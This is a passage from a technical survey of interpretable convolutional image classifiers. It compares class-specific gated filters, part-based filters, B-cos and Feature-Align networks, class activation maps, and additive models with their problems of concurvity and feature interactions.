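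Another test used adversarial images, which are deliberately altered in small ways to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Such an image still resembles its original class in early layers but resembles the wrong one in late layers. Class-specific filters should make this mismatch easier to detect. Liang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise adversarial images from the filter responses in every layer. For one common attack, its error rate was 3.3% with the gated network and 4.1% with the standard one. For two other attacks, the rates were 3.8% versus 4.2% and 5.9% versus 6.5%.

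The gated network was also more resistant to attacks that change a single pixel, which succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 14% for the standard network. Liang and colleagues guess that the gates make attacks harder by changing the distances within and between classes, but they say this still needs checking.

### A shortcut through the labels

Because the true label determines the gates, the gated path can reveal the label to the classifier. In the example above, the gates always set filters 1, 3 and 5 to zero for a photograph of a dog. The classifier could learn that this pattern of zeros means "dog", whatever filters 2 and 4 detect.

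Guo and colleagues saw this happen in PICNN, a later design that also has a standard and a gated path. When they gave the gated path the true label, its loss quickly fell to zero. They instead draw a label at random from the standard path's predicted probabilities, so the gated path no longer receives the true label. PICNN also replaces the fractional gates with random on-off switches. If a filter's probability for "dog" is 0.9, its switch is on for about nine in ten images labelled "dog".

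They then compared PICNN with their own run of Liang and colleagues' method. The table gives ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, including accuracy when the classifier receives only the filters assigned to the relevant class or only the remaining filters.

| Training | Accuracy, all filters | Only the class's filters | Only the other filters | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
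| Class-specific gates | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |

In this run, the gates reduced both accuracy and mutual information, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues had found. Mutual information was also lower than the standard network's on PASCAL VOC and a third dataset. Guo and colleagues used a larger network, pretrained weights and a different training procedure, and they had an interest in showing that their method was better. But it would also be a weakness if the gates worked only with carefully chosen settings.

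PICNN separates the classes much more clearly. It performs almost as well with only the relevant filters as with all of them, and badly when the relevant ones are removed. However, the loss in accuracy grows with the number of classes. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% on a dataset with 100 classes and from 61.9% to 55.5% on one with 200.

### Filters for parts of objects

A filter for "cat" might respond to a cat's head in one photograph and its legs in another. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) aimed to make each filter in the later layers respond to a single part of a single class, without part labels.

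Their method compares each feature map with a set of templates. If the map has n×n positions, there are n² positive templates, one centred on each position. With the published settings, a template is positive up to a quarter of the map's width from its centre and negative beyond that. One further template is negative everywhere and represents images without the part. The fit between a map and a template is the sum of their products, so a strong response near the centre improves the fit and a second one far away reduces it. The loss for a filter is

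loss = −MI(X; T)

where MI is the mutual information between the filter's feature maps X and the templates T. Minimising it has two effects. The filter becomes active for one class and silent for the others, and its activity gathers in one place.

A mask also stays in the network at test time. It multiplies each feature map by the template centred on that map's peak, which removes responses elsewhere. The mask does not need a label, unlike Liang and colleagues' gates.

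Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's strongest responses overlapped enough with its best-matching object part. For VGG-16 networks that each recognised one kind of animal, the average rose from 50% to 77%. The distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head also varied less. However, both measurements used the masked feature maps, while the standard networks had no mask, and a mask that leaves only one compact region is likely to improve the scores by itself.

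Most of the filters came to respond to animals' heads. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the work, adds that a learned part may have no name, for example because it covers the joint between two parts. It also assumes that classes do not share parts, so a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes need different filters.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that this method can represent only compact, ball-like parts. They want filters for irregular shapes and for regions such as the sky as well. Their compositional CNN therefore has no templates. It sorts the filters into groups and minimises

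loss = −Σ (similarity within group k) / (similarity of group k to all filters)

where the sum runs over the groups and the similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps plus 1. Filters in the same group learn to respond in the same places, and different groups learn to respond in different places. Training alternates between adjusting the network and regrouping the filters. For tasks with several classes, another term encourages each group to respond to few of them.

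The compositional filters responded to one part or region more consistently than Zhang and colleagues' filters at the same image coverage. Together, the compositional filters also covered much more of the image. The table compares the accuracy of three versions of VGG-16 on the animals from PASCAL VOC.

| Version of VGG-16 | One animal against other images | Six animals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 89.7% |
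| Part filters (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.4% | 91.6% |
| Compositional CNN (Shen and colleagues) | 97.1% | 87.5% |

Neither design is consistently better. Part filters improved accuracy on the six-animal task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because settling early on what each filter represents makes the rest of training easier. On the same task, the compositional CNN lost up to 2.2 points of accuracy with three of the four architectures that Shen and colleagues tried.

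### Designs from 2026 that keep the assignment

Several recent designs keep filters linked to classes in the finished network. Most of them use class-specific filters to make new training methods possible.

Standard training sends error signals backwards from the output through every layer. Forward-only methods train each layer separately, so each layer must make its own prediction. Earlier versions divided a layer's channels into fixed groups, one per class, and predicted the class whose group was most active. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment* (Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues, 2026) lets the layer learn the assignment. Each channel has a set of weights, one per class, that add up to 1. If a channel's weights are 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for car, a response of 5 adds 3.5, 1.0 and 0.5 to the three class scores. The final prediction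 combines the layers' predictions.

This matrix resembles the gate matrix, but it is part of the prediction and does not use the true label. A person can therefore see exactly how much each channel contributed to a layer's scores, although the channel's response still depends on all the layers before it. The network was more accurate than similar forward-only networks on three datasets, but still less accurate than networks trained the standard way.

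*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) instead fixes the assignment of filters to classes in advance. Every filter in every learned layer, including the first, belongs to one class. But each filter receives all the channels of the previous layer, so a "dog" filter in the second layer can use the output of "cat" filters in the first.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), a small router selects one module in each of several late layers and switches off the others, using the same rule in training and at test time. Modules come to specialise in certain classes through this competition, and no one assigns the classes. Because the router works from the image, the separation is a real property of the finished network, but a person must still find out why the router selected a particular module.

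### Does "dog" explain what a filter detects?

A filter's class name shows which images it responds to, but not what it detects in them. A filter for "dog" could detect snouts, fur or leads. BagNet's best evidence for a tench was often the fingers of the person holding the fish. A filter that detected those fingers could get a high mutual-information score for "tench", and removing it could stop the network from recognising the fish. Both tests would be correct, but the label "tench filter" would not show that the filter detects fingers.

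In Guo and colleagues' Grad-CAM heatmaps, the filters assigned to an animal highlighted its body or head, while the remaining filters mostly highlighted unimportant areas such as meadow and road. This is somewhat reassuring, but the examples were selected and the heatmaps show only location. Shen and colleagues make a related criticism, arguing that class-specific filters cannot represent details such as parts and regions.

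*LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) found that filters are often less consistent than their strongest responses suggest, and that weaker responses have to be examined as well. A "dog" filter might also respond, more weakly, to wolves, rugs or unrecognisable patterns.

The gates leave fewer filters to examine when a person wants to know why the network answered "dog". In the CIFAR-10 network, each class has about six of the 64 filters in the last layer. However, each filter is still the output of a deep CNN, with no restriction on how it combines the earlier layers.

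### Generic weights and specific responses

Class-specific filters seem to contradict the master key filters hypothesis, which holds that depthwise filters tend towards the same few shapes whatever the task. Part of the conflict arises because "filter" means a single grid of weights in a depthwise layer but a stack of grids, one per incoming channel, in the networks of Liang and colleagues. Each filter in the last layer of their ResNet-20 has 64 grids, so the choice of channels can make it class-specific even if every grid has one of the common shapes.

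The same distinction applies within a depthwise network. Suppose one channel responds to dogs and another to wheels, and both pass through the same blur with weights 1, 2, 1. In a photograph of a dog, three neighbouring values might be 0, 4, 8 in the first channel and 0, 0, 0 in the second, so the blur gives 16 and 0. A photograph of a car could give 0 and 16. The outputs are specific to dogs and wheels even though the filters are identical, because earlier layers mixed their channels differently.

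Gates and mutual-information scores concern the filters' responses, while the hypothesis concerns the weights of the grids, so both findings can hold for the same network. *ConceptFlow* (2025) also measured responses and found that filters in the last layer respond mainly to class-specific concepts, and those in the first layer to general patterns.

PICNN provides more direct support, because Guo and colleagues also applied it to MobileNetV2, which consists largely of depthwise separable convolutions. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2's mutual-information score rose from 0.208 to 0.261 and its accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6%. Channels in such a network can evidently become more class-specific. Guo and colleagues did not examine the shapes of the depthwise filters, so it is untested whether the shapes stayed generic while the responses changed.

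## Class activation maps, B-cos and Feature-Align networks: scores that add up without independent parts

Many standard CNNs can break a class score down into contributions from each part of a photograph, which assigning filters to classes does not do. They need no special training for this, because their last step is a sum. B-cos networks trace these contributions back to the pixels, and the Feature-Align CNN makes them visible in the raw feature maps. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but each one may depend on the rest of the image.

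### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with CNNs that average their last feature maps and then apply a linear layer. Let fk(i,j) be the response of filter k at row i and column j, and wk the weight that links this filter to a class. Leaving out constants, the class score is

s = Σk wk Σij fk(i,j)

s = Σij Σk wk fk(i,j)

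The second line only reorders the additions, as BagNet does. Its inner sum is the score of one location, and the grid of these scores is the class activation map (CAM).

Zhou and colleagues used class activation maps to locate objects. In each map, they kept the locations above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On ImageNet, their best network failed to name and locate the object within five guesses for 37.1% of images. This was close to AlexNet's 34.2%, although AlexNet was trained with hand-drawn boxes and their network only with class labels. A simpler way of choosing the boxes gave an error rate of 42.9%.

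Unlike BagNet's patch scores, these local scores are not independent, because each can draw on most of the photograph.

Karjauv measured this effect by covering the labelled object in ImageNet photographs and checking the local scores outside it. In Swin, a vision transformer, at least one background location favoured the object's class in 89.2% of images when the object was visible, but only 35.8% when covered. Much of the background evidence evidently came from the object. For ResNet-50 the share fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%, so its local scores seem to depend less on distant parts of the image than its huge receptive field would allow.

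Covering an object with a mask also adds something new to the picture. In a photograph of a garden spider, the locations on the web favoured "spider web", but some switched to "garden spider" when Karjauv masked the spider. Some also switched when Karjauv put the mask on the empty web after a generative model had painted the spider out, so the mask itself must have caused at least part of the change.

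### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM extends the idea to CNNs that do not end in an average and a linear layer. It replaces the weight wk with αk, the average over all locations of the derivative of the class score with respect to fk(i,j). The map is then

ReLU(Σk αk fk(i,j))

If the network ends in an average and a linear layer, the derivative is the same at every location and proportional to wk. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map, up to a constant scale, with its negative values set to zero. This changes the sum. For example, local scores of 5, 3 and −2 add up to 6, but Grad-CAM would show 5, 3 and 0, which add up to 8.

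In other networks, the derivative can differ from place to place, and averaging it can produce false evidence. If a filter matters only at the top of the image, its αk is still positive, so the map also gives positive scores wherever the filter responds at the bottom. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a CNN that could not use the lower part of the image, and maps of this kind still gave that part positive scores.

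### The B-cos unit

A class activation map stops at the last feature maps and is usually coarse. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed a network whose contributions go all the way back to the pixels. They replaced the weighted sum w · x, which standard units compute, with

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how well the input x lines up with it. B is a number the designer chooses, usually 2. With B = 1 the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear.

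For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. With weights (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so for B = 2 the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The output can never exceed the length of the input, and it equals that length only if the weights align perfectly with the input. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class. Böhle and colleagues call this alignment pressure, and a larger B increases it.

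### One matrix per image

For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number that rescales the unit's weights. A layer of B-cos units therefore multiplies its input by a matrix, although the matrix is different for each input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is

f(x) = W(x) x

The score for a class is the dot product of one row of W(x) and the image. Each term in the dot product is the contribution of one input value, so the contributions sum to the score.

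This works only if the network adds no constants, but standard networks add them, as biases, in their convolutions and normalisation layers. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that biases made up most of the difference between the scores of the two leading classes in some small networks. A map of pixel contributions would have left this out, so B-cos CNNs have no biases inside the network. They do add a fixed constant, the same for every class, before converting the score to a probability. The map is less complete for B-cos vision transformers, because part of their score comes from the position codes they add to the image patches.

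A ReLU network without biases also gives an exact sum of this kind. For any one image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so the whole network amounts to a single matrix. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, points out that the weights of a ReLU network do not generally align with the input as B-cos weights do. Shown as a picture, ReLU weights tend to look like noise, while the rows of W(x) in a B-cos network often resemble the object itself, such as a bird's head in its actual colours.

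### Two pixels

The matrix depends on the whole image, so changing one pixel can alter the contribution of another. Suppose a single B-cos unit with B = 2 computes the score for an image with two pixels, whose values are 3 and 4. The table shows the effect of changing the second pixel to 0.

| Weights | Image | Contribution of pixel 1 | Contribution of pixel 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
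| (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 0) | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

The contributions add up to the score in every row. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the second pixel contributes 3.20, but removing it lowers the score by 3.92. The other 0.72 comes from the first pixel, whose contribution shrinks although its value stays the same. With weights (1, 0), the second pixel contributes nothing, yet removing it raises the score by 1.20 because the image then lines up better with the weights.

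Real B-cos networks have no pixel value that means "absent". They store each pixel as six numbers, r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g and 1−b, so that dark areas can contribute too. A black pixel becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Removing a pixel therefore means replacing it with another colour, and the result depends on which colour is chosen.

### Accuracy and localisation

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, and the first version was also up to 60% slower than a standard network of the same size. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) therefore converted existing networks to B-cos networks by setting B to 2, deleting the biases and training them further. The table combines their top-1 accuracies on ImageNet with those of Böhle and colleagues.

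| Network | Standard | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | – |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

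Older CNNs lose little or no accuracy with B-cos, though the converted networks had extra training. ConvNeXt-Tiny loses more, 5 points, which Böhle and colleagues attribute to a training procedure that others had tuned specifically for ConvNeXt. Conversion saves time, but the ResNet-50 trained longer from scratch beat the converted one by 2.2 points.

To test the contribution maps, Böhle and colleagues joined nine photographs of different classes into a 3×3 grid. For each class, they measured the share of positive evidence that fell on that class's photograph. A map that spread its evidence evenly would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50's contribution maps scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, scored about 27% on the standard ResNet-50 and 58% on the B-cos version. Grad-CAM also did well, but its maps are much coarser.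 Arya and colleagues found that their converted networks located the photographs about as well as the original B-cos networks.

The grid test measures whether the evidence lies in the right place, but not whether removing a region would change the score by the amount shown on the map.

An exact map can also be hard to read. Some B-cos networks learned to collect large positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, then use the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, but a viewer could learn nothing about the object from them. Böhle and colleagues solved this by changing the training targets so that training no longer rewarded very low scores for the wrong classes.

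In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found that B-cos maps of chest X-rays often had a grid pattern over the lungs. The pattern arises when a layer keeps only every second position without first smoothing the feature map. It is a real part of the computation, so a faithful map has to include it. Arya and colleagues removed the grid by adding the smoothing.

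On X-rays with and without pneumonia, the smoothed versions of ConvNeXt-Base were about 79% accurate, compared with 81% for the standard network. They detected about 80% of the pneumonia cases, compared with only 45% for the standard network, but raised more false alarms. Their maps are cleaner but still far from outlining the disease. Smoothing raised the average overlap between the maps and the radiologists' boxes from 1.4% to about 2% with ConvNeXt-Base, and from about 5% to 10% with ResNet-50.

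*FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of recurring features. The aim is to divide a score among concepts as well as pixels.

### The Feature-Align CNN

The Feature-Align CNN keeps ordinary convolutions and changes how the layers connect. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, argue that standard layers shuffle their channels needlessly, so that channel 12 in one layer has nothing to do with channel 12 in the next. Their network computes the feature maps X of layer L as

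X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) X_(L−1) + (1/L) tanh(F(X_(L−1))))

where F is a block of ordinary layers. In layer 10, for instance, each channel keeps 90% of its previous value, and the new block can add or subtract at most 0.1.

The network ends with a group of feature maps for each class, six per class in the networks for 100 classes. Each class's score is the average of all values in its group. No learned weights come after these maps, and the network divides each score by the sum of all scores to get the final output.

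Farvardin and Chapman prove that averaging a class's maps gives exactly its Grad-CAM map. The class score is a plain average, so its derivative is the same positive constant everywhere in the class's own maps and zero in all the others. Grad-CAM therefore weights the class's own maps equally and ignores the rest. The maps contain no negative values, so the ReLU removes nothing, and the result still adds up to the class score, apart from a constant scale. This means a single run of the network provides the maps for all classes without computing gradients.

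A second proof shows that, after rescaling, no value in a feature map of a 24-layer network can change by more than 1/24 from one layer to the next. A user can therefore watch a class's maps develop gradually. For a photograph of a stork, the early maps responded to the grass, and from layer 12 onwards they concentrated on the bird. But over 24 layers these small changes can add up to the whole range from 0 to 1, so a channel could still mean something quite different at the end from what it meant at the start.

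The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 classes from ImageNet. The first three networks had the same training, without the usual refinements.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-Align CNN | 93.1% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| Same network with ordinary connections and linear layer | 93.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
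| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.9% | 77.3% | 83.4% |

The constraints did not reduce accuracy here, and on the ImageNet classes they raised it by almost 5 points. A ResNet-18 with standard training was slightly more accurate on all three datasets. Farvardin and Chapman did not report results for the Feature-Align CNN with standard training or on the full ImageNet.

They also removed growing shares of the pixels according to different maps and recorded the accuracy that remained. They describe the test as removing the most important pixels, but they count high remaining accuracy as a success, which makes sense only if the least important pixels go first. The other methods included RISE and K-Occlusion, which hide parts of the image and run the network again, often thousands of times. These did better when up to 20% of the pixels were gone. Between 40% and 60%, the Feature-Align maps did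 about as well, and beyond that they beat K-Occlusion. (The comparison with Grad-CAM in the last layer is no test, because the two maps are identical.)

Farvardin and Chapman suggest that the weaker start occurs because the Feature-Align maps lack negative evidence. RISE and K-Occlusion can mark a rubbish bin as evidence against "crate", so removing the bin can raise accuracy. The Feature-Align maps contain no negative values, so they cannot mark the bin this way. The bin can still lower the final output for "crate", because the network divides by the sum of all the scores. If "crate" scores 6 and all the other classes together score 2, the output for "crate" is 0.75. If the bin raises the other classes' total to 6, the output falls to 0.5, but the map for "crate" may look the same.

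### Exact sums and changed images

In a separable score, each term fi(xi) depends only on its own part of the image. The scores of these networks have the looser form

s(x) = c1(x) + ... + cn(x)

where each term may depend on the whole image x. This form alone is a very weak requirement. One could divide any score equally among all the pixels, and the shares would add up perfectly while explaining nothing. CAM and B-cos maps are informative because of how they compute the shares, and the fact that the shares add up is only a minimum condition.

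Because their parts don't have to be independent, these networks can use large shapes and context. The B-cos ResNet-50 was almost 15 points more accurate on ImageNet than BagNet-33, and its maps show individual pixels instead of overlapping patches. Böhle and colleagues also made contribution maps for units inside the network and found that several responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if they occur mostly in certain classes.

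For a changed image, however, the map is no longer valid. If d is the change, the score of a B-cos network changes by

W(x) d + [W(x + d) − W(x)] (x + d)

The first term is what a user would predict from the original map. The second comes from the change in the matrix, which the map does not contain. In the two-pixel example with weights (0.6, 0.8), the first term is −3.20 and the second is −0.72. In a separable model, the unchanged pixel's contribution would have stayed the same.

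A B-cos map can wrongly predict the effect of even a tiny change to the input. With weights (1, 0), raising the second pixel from 4 to 4.1 lowers the score from 1.80 to about 1.77, although the map gives this pixel a weight of zero. A ReLU network without biases is better in this one respect, because its matrix stays the same until some ReLU switches on or off. The matrix therefore correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change.

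A radiologist with a B-cos map can therefore see how the evidence in an X-ray added up to "pneumonia", but not what the score would have been without a particular shadow. To find out, they would have to edit out the shadow and run the network again. That gives the exact score for the edited image, but the network may also react to traces of the editing, as Karjauv's masked spider web shows.

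## When separate contributions mislead: correlated features and interactions

Contributions can mislead readers about why an image belongs to a class, even if each one depends only on its own part of the input. When two properties are correlated, training may split the contribution between them almost arbitrarily. If a class depends on a combination of properties, the sum either misclassifies images or relies on a term that does not measure what its name suggests.

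### Identical predictions, different credit

Suppose bananas turn yellow and develop brown spots at the same rate as they ripen. Colour c and spottiness t both run from −1 to 1, average zero, and are equal in every training photograph. The table shows three models' scores for "ripe" for a banana with c = t = 0.8 and for an unusual one that is yellow but has few spots (c = 0.8, t = −0.2).

| Model | Colour term | Spot term | Score | Score, unusual banana |
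|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| c + 2t | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| −2c + 5t | −1.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

The models agree on every training photograph, so accuracy on similar photographs does not distinguish them. Yet spots have no effect on the first model's ripeness score, and yellow lowers the third's. Each set of bars correctly describes its model, but none of them shows what makes a banana ripe.

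Even when every term is centred to average zero, so that no constant can move between terms, concurvity can leave the individual terms poorly determined. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define concurvity as a case where a function of one input nearly equals a sum of functions of the others. If h1(x1) ≈ h2(x2) throughout the data, adding any multiple of h1 to the first term and subtracting the same multiple of h2 from the second barely changes the predictions. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives a real example from Californian housing data, where the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data determine the sum of their two terms well but not each term separately.

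The terms a model learns can be correlated even when its inputs are not. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) used a random number Z as one feature and its absolute value |Z| as another. The two are uncorrelated, but a network that receives Z can easily compute |Z|. When the target was |Z|, the two learned terms had a correlation of 0.92.

Siems and colleagues also trained the same additive model on the Californian house prices 60 times, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of correlated features varied widely from run to run. Two of them, the number of households and the population, received large contributions that mostly cancelled each other out. The importance of median income, which is nearly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly varied.

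### What a concurvity penalty costs

Siems and colleagues discourage such cancelling by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss + λ × (average of |Corr(fi, fj)| over all pairs of terms)

On the house-price data, this reduced the average correlation between terms from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made the importances more consistent. The test error rose by about 10%.

The penalty selects one of many possible explanations, which may not be the true one. When Siems and colleagues made two features identical, the model relied on one or the other at random. When the correlation was 0.9 and only one feature mattered, the model usually chose the right one. Zhang and colleagues point out that uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other in non-linear ways, which the penalty does not detect. They also trained additive models on simulated data with two sets of three inputs. One set included a variable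 that directly affected the outcome, and the other replaced it with one that had only an indirect effect. The errors were 0.528 and 0.539, about one standard deviation apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest giving experts several good models instead of one.

The penalty has a further drawback for an image classifier. If colour and texture are both good evidence for "apple", both scores should be high for apples and low for bananas, which makes them correlated. The interpretability score that Dimas and colleagues use for EPU-CNN is based on the ideal that all four scores agree in sign. A strong concurvity penalty would push the model away from that ideal and might suppress a property that distinguishes the classes.

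### Image terms that absorb other causes

An image can reveal many facts that a designer would prefer to treat separately. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex is correlated with misuse for social reasons, and a network can infer sex from a scan. If the model receives only the scan, it learns

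f(scan) + E[g(sex) | scan]

where f is the scan's own effect, g is the effect of sex, and E[g(sex) | scan] is the average effect of sex among people with such a scan. The network then predicts more misuse for any male-looking brain, even a perfectly healthy one.

Even when the model has a separate term for sex, the scan network can still compute sex from the scan and account for part of its effect. In a small sample, a flexible network can also match the sex term by memorising the training scans. The training loss may then converge even though the effect is split arbitrarily between the two terms. In simulations with artificial images, training both terms together recovered the image's true effect only when there was plenty of data.

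Pfeuffer and colleagues instead train the network on one part of the data and refit only its last layer, together with the sex term, on another part. The refit has to estimate far fewer weights, and in the simulations this method found the true effect with less data. On real brain scans with a confounder added deliberately, it predicted almost as well as a model trained on unconfounded data. The method suits a simple term for a known variable, such as sex or scanner type. It is harder to apply to EPU-CNN because all of that model's terms are flexible image networks.

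Pfeuffer and colleagues also prove that making predictions uncorrelated with sex does not generally remove the bias. If sex affects the brain and the brain affects drinking, part of the scan's true effect is correlated with sex, so decorrelating the predictions removes that part.

*Neural Additive Image Model* (Reuter, Thielmann and Saefken, 2024) combines photographs and tables in a similar way. It gives each table column its own network and adds one term for the image. An autoencoder first turns the image into a list of numbers, and it can turn such a list back into an image. To see what the image term responds to, a user moves gradually from one image's numbers to another's and plots the term's value beside the pictures generated along the way.

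In the simulated tests, the outcome depended on three numerical features and either the horizontal position of a white square or the redness of a plain-coloured image. With 100,000 training examples, the model recovered all the effects well, and the image term explained between 88% and 99.6% of the variation in the true image effect. However, the simulation drew the numerical features independently of the images, so they shared no predictive information that the model could attribute to the wrong term.

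Reuter and colleagues predicted Airbnb rental prices from six tabular features and the host's profile photograph. Adding the photograph raised the share of price variation explained from 41% to 48% in Cape Town and from 47% to 50% in New York. In Cape Town, making the faces more "attractive" raised the predicted price. But the six features did not include the rental's location. If hosts in expensive districts tend to look different in their photographs, the image term may be capturing the effect of the district. Reuter and colleagues randomly leave out terms during training to make the contributions better defined, and acknowledge that stronger methods may be needed when images are correlated with other features.

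### Red and round, or yellow and long

Additive scores have another limit that no amount of data can remove. Suppose an object belongs to a class if it is red and round, or yellow and long. Let f be the colour term, g the shape term and b a constant. The score has to be positive for members of the class and negative for other objects:

b + f(red) + g(round) > 0

b + f(yellow) + g(long) > 0

b + f(red) + g(long) < 0

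b + f(yellow) + g(round) < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2b + f(red) + f(yellow) + g(round) + g(long) > 0. Adding the last two gives the same sum, but it has to be less than zero. No functions f and g can satisfy both, so the model must get at least one of the four cases wrong.

The model can get three of the four cases right, but training may not achieve even that. If the four cases are equally common, the cross-entropy is lowest when every score is zero and every probability is 50%. Both bars would then be flat, and a reader would conclude that neither colour nor shape matters, although together they determine the class.

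*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) measures a similar failure on simulated data. The outcome was x2 sin(4πx1) + x2 plus noise, where x2 was either −1 or 1, so changing the sign of x2 reversed the effect of x1. With independent inputs, a neural additive model had an error of 0.711, compared with 0.107 for a model that allows interactions. The product term x2 sin(4πx1) has a typical size of 0.707, so the additive model had learned almost none of it. When the inputs were strongly correlated, its error fell only to 0.609.

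Correlation can also hide the problem entirely. If every red object in the training set is round and every yellow one is long, the data contain only two of the four combinations of color and shape. Either the color term or the shape term is then enough to separate red apples from yellow bananas. The limit would only become visible when someone photographed a yellow apple or a red banana.

### Adding terms for pairs

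The usual remedy is to add a term that takes both properties as input. For the class above, f12(colour, shape) could be 1 for red-round and yellow-long objects and −1 for the others. A person can still read this term, but as a table of four values instead of two separate bars.

Pair terms also create a new way to shift credit between terms. One could add 0.5 to the colour term for red and subtract 0.5 from both red entries in the table without changing any score. To prevent this, some models require each pair term to average zero over either input while the other stays fixed. The table of 1s and −1s meets this condition if the colours and shapes are equally common.

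The cost of pair terms grows with the number of features. In a neural basis model, one network serves all the pairs. Radenovic and colleagues write each pair term as

fij(xi, xj) = bij1 u1(xi, xj) + ... + bijK uK(xi, xj)

where the shared network computes the functions u1 to uK, and each pair has only its own weights b. They recommend K = 200. For their larger set of bird photographs, this took 66 million weights, compared with 320 million when each pair had its own network. Without pair terms, the model needed only 0.5 million.

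The table shows how often these models named the right species from the 278 attribute scores.

| Model | 200 species | 1,486 species |
|---|---|---|
| One term per attribute | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| With pair terms | 77.7% | 46.8% |
| Unrestricted network | 76.8% | 45.8% |

Interactions between attributes made little difference with 200 species but added 4.5 points with 1,486, perhaps because similar species are more often distinguished by combinations of attributes. These figures may understate the role of interactions, because the attribute scores already include some interactions.

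Pairs of features are not always enough. When Radenovic and colleagues predicted forest type from tabular data, accuracy was 89.1% with pairs and 96.3% with triplets. However, they consider triplets too hard to visualise to count as interpretable.

A tensor polynomial additive model works directly on the grid of pixels. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model*, compute the score as

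s(X) = b + Σ λkr ⟨Ukr, X⟩^k

where X is the image and each U is a learned template of the same size. The brackets mean multiplying the image and the template pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The model raises the result to the power k and weights it by λ. With k = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, while k = 2 brings in every pair of pixels at once.

The red-round rule shows why squaring helps. Let colour be 1 for red and −1 for yellow, and let shape be 1 for round and −1 for long. The score (colour + shape)² − 2 is then 2 for class members, which are either red and round or yellow and long, and −2 for everything else. Expanding the square gives the term 2 × colour × shape, which a sum of separate colour and shape terms cannot produce.

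Squared templates also need fewer weights. A 28×28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but a template has only 784 weights, or 56 if it is the product of one column and one row. Chen and colleagues also apply smaller templates to patches of the image. The contributions remain exact, but a person learns much less from an interaction between two pixels than from one between "red" and "round".

### When the colour network sees shape

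EPU-CNN has no pair terms, but Gatoula and colleagues write that it "effectively accommodates complex feature interactions". Their reasons are that each sub-network can learn non-linear patterns within its own map and that joint training makes the sub-networks complement each other.

The first reason is correct, but it concerns interactions within one map. The second fails because the proof covers every pair of functions f and g that joint training could produce. The final sigmoid doesn't help either, because it never changes which side of 50% a score falls on. If the colour term depended only on colour and the texture and brightness terms only on shape, EPU-CNN could not learn the red-round rule however it was trained.

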